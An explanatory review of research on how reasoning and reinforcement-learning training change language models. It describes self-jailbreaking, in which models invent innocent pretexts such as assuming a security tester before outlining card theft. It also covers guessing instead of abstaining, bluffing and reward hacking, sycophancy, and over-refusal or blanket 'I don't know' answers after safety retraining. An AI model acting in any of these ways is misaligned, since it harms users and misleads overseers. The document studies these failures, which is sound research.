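Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open models that had learned to reason on mathematics, science or code. They gave the models 313 plainly harmful requests without trying to trick them. The versions without reasoning training gave harmful answers to under 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to 60–95%.

The clearest example is the s1.1 family. Its developers took Qwen2.5 models that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests, then trained them to imitate 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. Nothing in those solutions concerned safety.

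In many traces, the model notes that the request is harmful and then invents an innocent purpose for it. When a user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other traces, the model assumed that the request was for a story, a class or a hypothetical discussion. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the "jailbreak" prompts used to get around a model's safety training. They searched the s1.1 training data for phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

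These excuses appeared in only 20–60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the new tendency to comply is broader than the habit of making excuses.

GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even for a mostly unhelpful answer with one usable detail. This strict scoring can't explain most of the increase, because s1.1-7B gave an outline with specific details in about 90% of the 102 self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach studied most closely.

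### Knowing and being willing

Yong and Bach gave the reasoning models only harmful requests and asked whether each one was safe. The models called 95–99% of them unsafe, but a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *R1-ACT*, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 told the harmful requests from the harmless ones about as well as ordinary instruction-following models did.

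Yong and Bach also report that the trace correctly described the request as harmful in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. This partly follows from their definition of self-jailbreaking, since they instructed the GPT-5 judge to look for traces containing both a recognition of the harm and an argument for disregarding it.

The models can therefore still recognise harm, even though they seldom refuse. Yong and Bach tracked two directions in s1.1-7B's activations, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the model's activations pointed strongly towards compliance, while those of its starting model pointed strongly against it. Training had already made the model more willing to comply before it began to reason, so it is too simple to say that these models know a request is harmful and fulfil it anyway.

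On average, an excuse then raised the compliance reading by a further 3.1 and lowered the reading for perceived harm by 2.9. When the researchers kept the earlier text and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer made an excuse, the readings changed by 0.2 or less. Strengthening the signal for harm after an excuse brought back many refusals. The excuses therefore help produce the answer rather than just rationalise it, and they change how the model represents the request. On Schwitzgebel's account, a believer keeps a view unless contrary evidence turns up, but here the model makes up the evidence itself. It can judge the request correctly when asked, but that judgement often doesn't last to the end of the reasoning trace.

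When In and colleagues asked the models to decide whether a request was harmful before responding, compliance with harmful requests fell from 80% to 55% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 83% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the models had stored the relevant knowledge but weren't using it. That can explain only some of the failures, because both models still fulfilled about half of the harmful requests when told to judge them first.

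### Fifty safety examples

Yong and Bach then added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 worked solutions and trained s1.1-7B again from the same starting model. The new version gave harmful answers to 4.9% of the requests, compared with 80.2% for the original, and was just as good at mathematics and science. Because they retrained from the starting model, this experiment shows that the added examples can prevent the loss of refusals, but doesn't test whether they can restore refusals a model has already lost.

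The 50 examples mostly stopped the new model from acting on its excuses, but it still made them in the traces before about 37% of its safe answers. The examples also protected it less well against users who tried to get around its refusals. Three common methods produced harmful answers 14–17% of the time, and a large collection of prompts designed for this purpose produced them 20% of the time. More examples of the same kind helped little. On that collection, a Llama model gave harmful answers 24.6% of the time after 50 safety examples and 21.4% after 1,000.

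Yong and Bach's safety tests included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the new model may be refusing more requests of every kind. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did this after they trained it on its own safety reasoning.

Repairing the safety of a finished reasoning model seems to reduce its reasoning ability more. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 refusals. In one version, each refusal followed a short, fixed thought, and in the other it followed long reasoning. For comparison, an instruction-following Qwen model without reasoning training gave harmful answers to 16.7% of their test prompts and scored 40.4% on the GPQA science questions.

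| Reasoning model | Harmful answers, no repair | Harmful answers, short refusals | Harmful answers, reasoned refusals | GPQA, no repair | GPQA, short refusals | GPQA, reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

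Short refusals removed nearly all the harmful answers but also eliminated the gains in science, perhaps because they taught the models to stop reasoning early. Reasoned refusals reduced accuracy less, but they halved the harmful answers in only one model and didn't reduce them at all in another.

A model that fulfils 80% of plainly harmful requests is disposed to comply, even if a little more training would change that. If being easy to prevent made this habit shallow, the original refusals were shallow too, since training on 1,000 solutions that never mentioned safety removed most of them. The safer version of s1.1-7B reasons equally well, which counts against the idea that learning to reason makes a model compliant by itself.

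### Imitation, reinforcement learning or any further training

Yong and Bach write that reinforcement learning alone also produces self-jailbreaking, but neither of their two examples shows that reinforcement learning removed refusals. One, an Nvidia model, had already been distilled from R1. The other, the GRPO model from Huan and colleagues' comparison, started from a purely pre-trained model and so had no refusal training to lose. The R1-distilled models tested by Yong and Bach and by Huang and colleagues also had no refusal training to lose, since DeepSeek built them on purely pre-trained models.

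The clear cases are s1.1 and LIMO, which both learned by imitating solutions. On Huang and colleagues' prompts, the share of harmful answers rose from 16.7% to 60.4% for s1.1 but only to 29.5% for LIMO, so the choice of solutions seems to matter a great deal.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that RLVR doesn't have this effect. They sort a model's possible responses to a prompt into types. Let s be the chance that a response of some type is safe and g the chance that it earns the reward. If training maximises the reward but also penalises departures from the starting model, with strength β, the change in safety is at most

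|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β),

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. If safe and unsafe responses to a harmful request are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The proof assumes that training can adjust the model's response to each prompt separately. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can change responses to requests that were not in the training data. The proof also relies on the penalty that many developers have dropped.

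Cho and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the proof. They tested RLVR versions of Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts and found that the training maintained or improved safety. One of these versions and s1.1-32B, which they also tested, started from the same 32-billion-parameter instruction-following model. But the team trained its own models on school arithmetic and stopped early, and longer training might do more damage.

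Further training of almost any kind may also weaken refusals. Yong and Bach, like Cho and colleagues, cite earlier findings that fine-tuning ordinary models on harmless data makes them refuse less. Yong and Bach think reasoning models differ because they still recognise harm, and so haven't simply forgotten their safety training. But a model could lose the habit of refusing and keep its knowledge of harm, which is roughly what happened when Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3. A better control would be to train the same Qwen model on only the final answers to the same 1,000 problems, then measure both recognition and refusal.

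### Answering questions that have no answer

If a user says that a vet has prescribed her dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, the model should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer and counted how often models abstained, whether by admitting ignorance, expressing doubt or pointing out what was missing.

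Kirichenko and colleagues compared s1.1-32B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 with the instruction-following models they were trained from. The two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They often made up the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in the trace. Letting them think for longer generally made them worse at abstaining. Both had learned by imitation, but the researchers also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its post-training and found that it abstained less often after RLVR.

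Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when they didn't know. When the models were then tested on unanswerable questions, training had in some cases cut the rate of "I don't know" by more than 80%, although the starting rates were already low. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 30% to 8% on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems.

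Next, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to those. Another model, o3-mini, had written the unanswerable problems by altering real ones. For example, one refers to "some positive integers" where the original gave the numbers from 1 to 2015.

| Starting model | "I don't know", mathematics: ordinary RL | 10% unanswerable | "I don't know", facts: ordinary RL | 10% unanswerable | MATH-500: ordinary RL | 10% unanswerable |
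|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pre-trained only) | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 70% | 70% |

Three of the models ended up abstaining far more often than they had before any reinforcement learning, so the training did more than restore their original behavior. The smallest model's abstention rate barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly held, but the three Qwen models lost 7–10 points on one set of 40 competition problems.

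The models learned from mathematics to say "I don't know" to up to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but they may have learned to say it too readily, because Shi and colleagues didn't test them on factual questions that do have answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports this problem in a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain. The model abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%.

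As with harmful requests, reasoning models may notice that a question is unanswerable without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes an intervention that made them abstain more, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, and shortened their responses to unanswerable questions by 30–50%. Without such an intervention, reasoning models think at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

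### Why guessing pays

Under the usual RLVR reward, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, while "I don't know" gets no reward, so guessing is better even with a 1% chance of being right. When one of eight sampled answers is a lucky guess, GRPO makes that guess more likely and every "I don't know" in the group less likely. The model can therefore lose the habit of abstaining even if it trains only on answerable questions, because "I don't know" is never rewarded on them.

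Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, changed the reward to 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess now earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so it pays only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They compared this reward with one that gave −1 for everything except a right answer, and with fine-tuning on correct answers. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions.

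| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Imitating correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| | RL, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | RL, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Imitating correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| | RL, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
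| | RL, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Imitation training removed abstention as completely as reinforcement learning did, because its examples always contained a definite answer. The loss therefore isn't specific to reinforcement learning, or even to learning to reason. Any training that never favours "I don't know" could plausibly cause it. Reinforcement learning with the three-way reward produced a habit of abstaining, so the algorithm itself doesn't cause the loss.

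Qwen's accuracy was 10 points lower with the three-way reward than with the two-way reward, and Llama's was almost 6 points lower. Developers who compete on accuracy therefore have a reason to prefer the two-way reward, even though it trains models to guess.

After reasoning training, models also seem to give more wrong answers to questions that do have answers. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, including DeepSeek's R1 with V3 and several distilled models with instruction-following ones, and found that the reasoning models gave more false answers on three benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the evidence that thinking helps a model recall facts, because that evidence came from turning thinking on and off in the same trained model. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of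 R1's errors to faulty reasoning steps. They didn't examine questions where R1 did better, so these cases can't show whether reasoning does more harm than good.

### Predicting when a model learns to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether such habits can be predicted from the reward. Under their rule, training favors honesty when p · r, the average reward for an honest attempt, exceeds b, the reward for an unchecked claim. They tried the rule on code as well as the logic task. A failing input can prove that a program has a bug, but no test can prove that a program is correct, so the model receives b whenever it calls a program correct.

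Bottman and Oblomkov ran seven sets of experiments on logic, code and school mathematics. Honesty never collapsed in runs where p · r exceeded b. Some runs with p · r slightly below b also stayed honest, because the model got better at producing proofs before bluffing took over. To confirm this, they paired such runs with others that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine pairs with p · r below b, five of the runs with real checking stayed honest and two ended somewhere between honesty and collapse, while honesty collapsed in all nine runs with random rewards.

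Raising the reward for honest answers doesn't always help. When p · r was three times b, two code models called working programs buggy more often after training. The share of correct programs they recognised as correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

Rewards that pay for abstaining can fail in a similar way. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. Abstaining then pays better on average when

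λ > p / (1 − p).

Bottman and Oblomkov's model could solve about 70% of its school mathematics problems, so the threshold penalty was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3 it kept answering, but with a penalty of about 9 it learned to claim ignorance of nearly everything. The three-way reward in *TruthRL* sets λ to 1, which is mild enough to avoid this for a model that is usually right. The experiments used small models and deliberately flawed rewards, but they show that reinforcement learning can teach honesty, bluffing or false modesty, depending on what the developer rewards.

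### Sycophancy stage by stage

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this by testing three models after each stage of training. For two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, the last stage was RLVR.

Each model took three tests. In the first, a user objected to the model's correct answers with increasingly forceful arguments, and the score was how often the model abandoned its answers. In the second, a user described his background and beliefs and asked for the model's opinion, and a score of 50% was neutral. The third measured flattery and evasiveness in personal advice.

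| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up right answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
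| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training began. The pre-trained models already gave up correct answers often, and fine-tuning on examples made both models much more flattering. But other models that had gone through preference training wrote many of those examples, so human preferences may still be an indirect cause.

The exception is OLMo 3's tendency to share the user's opinion, which rose by 11.7 points during RLVR, more than in any other stage. Tülu 3's rose by only 1.5 points, but it was already at 92%, so it had little room to rise. On the other two tests, RLVR changed the scores by between −1.1 and +4.1 points.

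An increase of nearly 12 points in opinions is hard to explain on the overlay view, and its cause is hard to trace. Yang and colleagues scored the examples used in the earlier stages for sycophancy, but for reinforcement learning, developers publish only the prompts and rewards, so there were no responses to score. Because the result comes from one model and one test, it is a reason to look for the effect in other models and tests, but it doesn't prove that RLVR makes models agreeable. For sycophancy in general, there is stronger evidence that imitating ordinary examples is a cause, and those examples didn't have to involve long reasoning.

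### From one habit to broader misalignment

Yong and Bach describe self-jailbreaking as a kind of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Earlier experiments, some on reasoning models, had produced emergent misalignment by training on harmful data such as insecure code. Yong and Bach consider self-jailbreaking more worrying because the training data was harmless.

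The comparison uses the term too broadly. The models helped users who asked for something harmful, but the tests didn't measure whether the models deceived anyone or caused harm unprompted. A model can do whatever it is told without having bad aims of its own, and the two problems pose different dangers.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend, could also cause broader misalignment. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests might become less honest elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models were reward hackers, and measurements of them show one way a habit can spread. In the logic task, training on provable statements initially changed a model's verdicts on unprovable ones about as much as training on the unprovable ones did, so even the models that ended up honest bluffed slightly more at first. Similarly, after 30 steps of training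 only on buggy programs, a code model didn't call any of the correct programs correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov saw that spread within one task, the only one they tested. Abstention spread further, since Shi and colleagues' models learned from mathematics problems to say "I don't know" about facts. Reinforcement learning can therefore carry a habit into subjects that the reward never covered, and there is no obvious reason why only good habits would spread.
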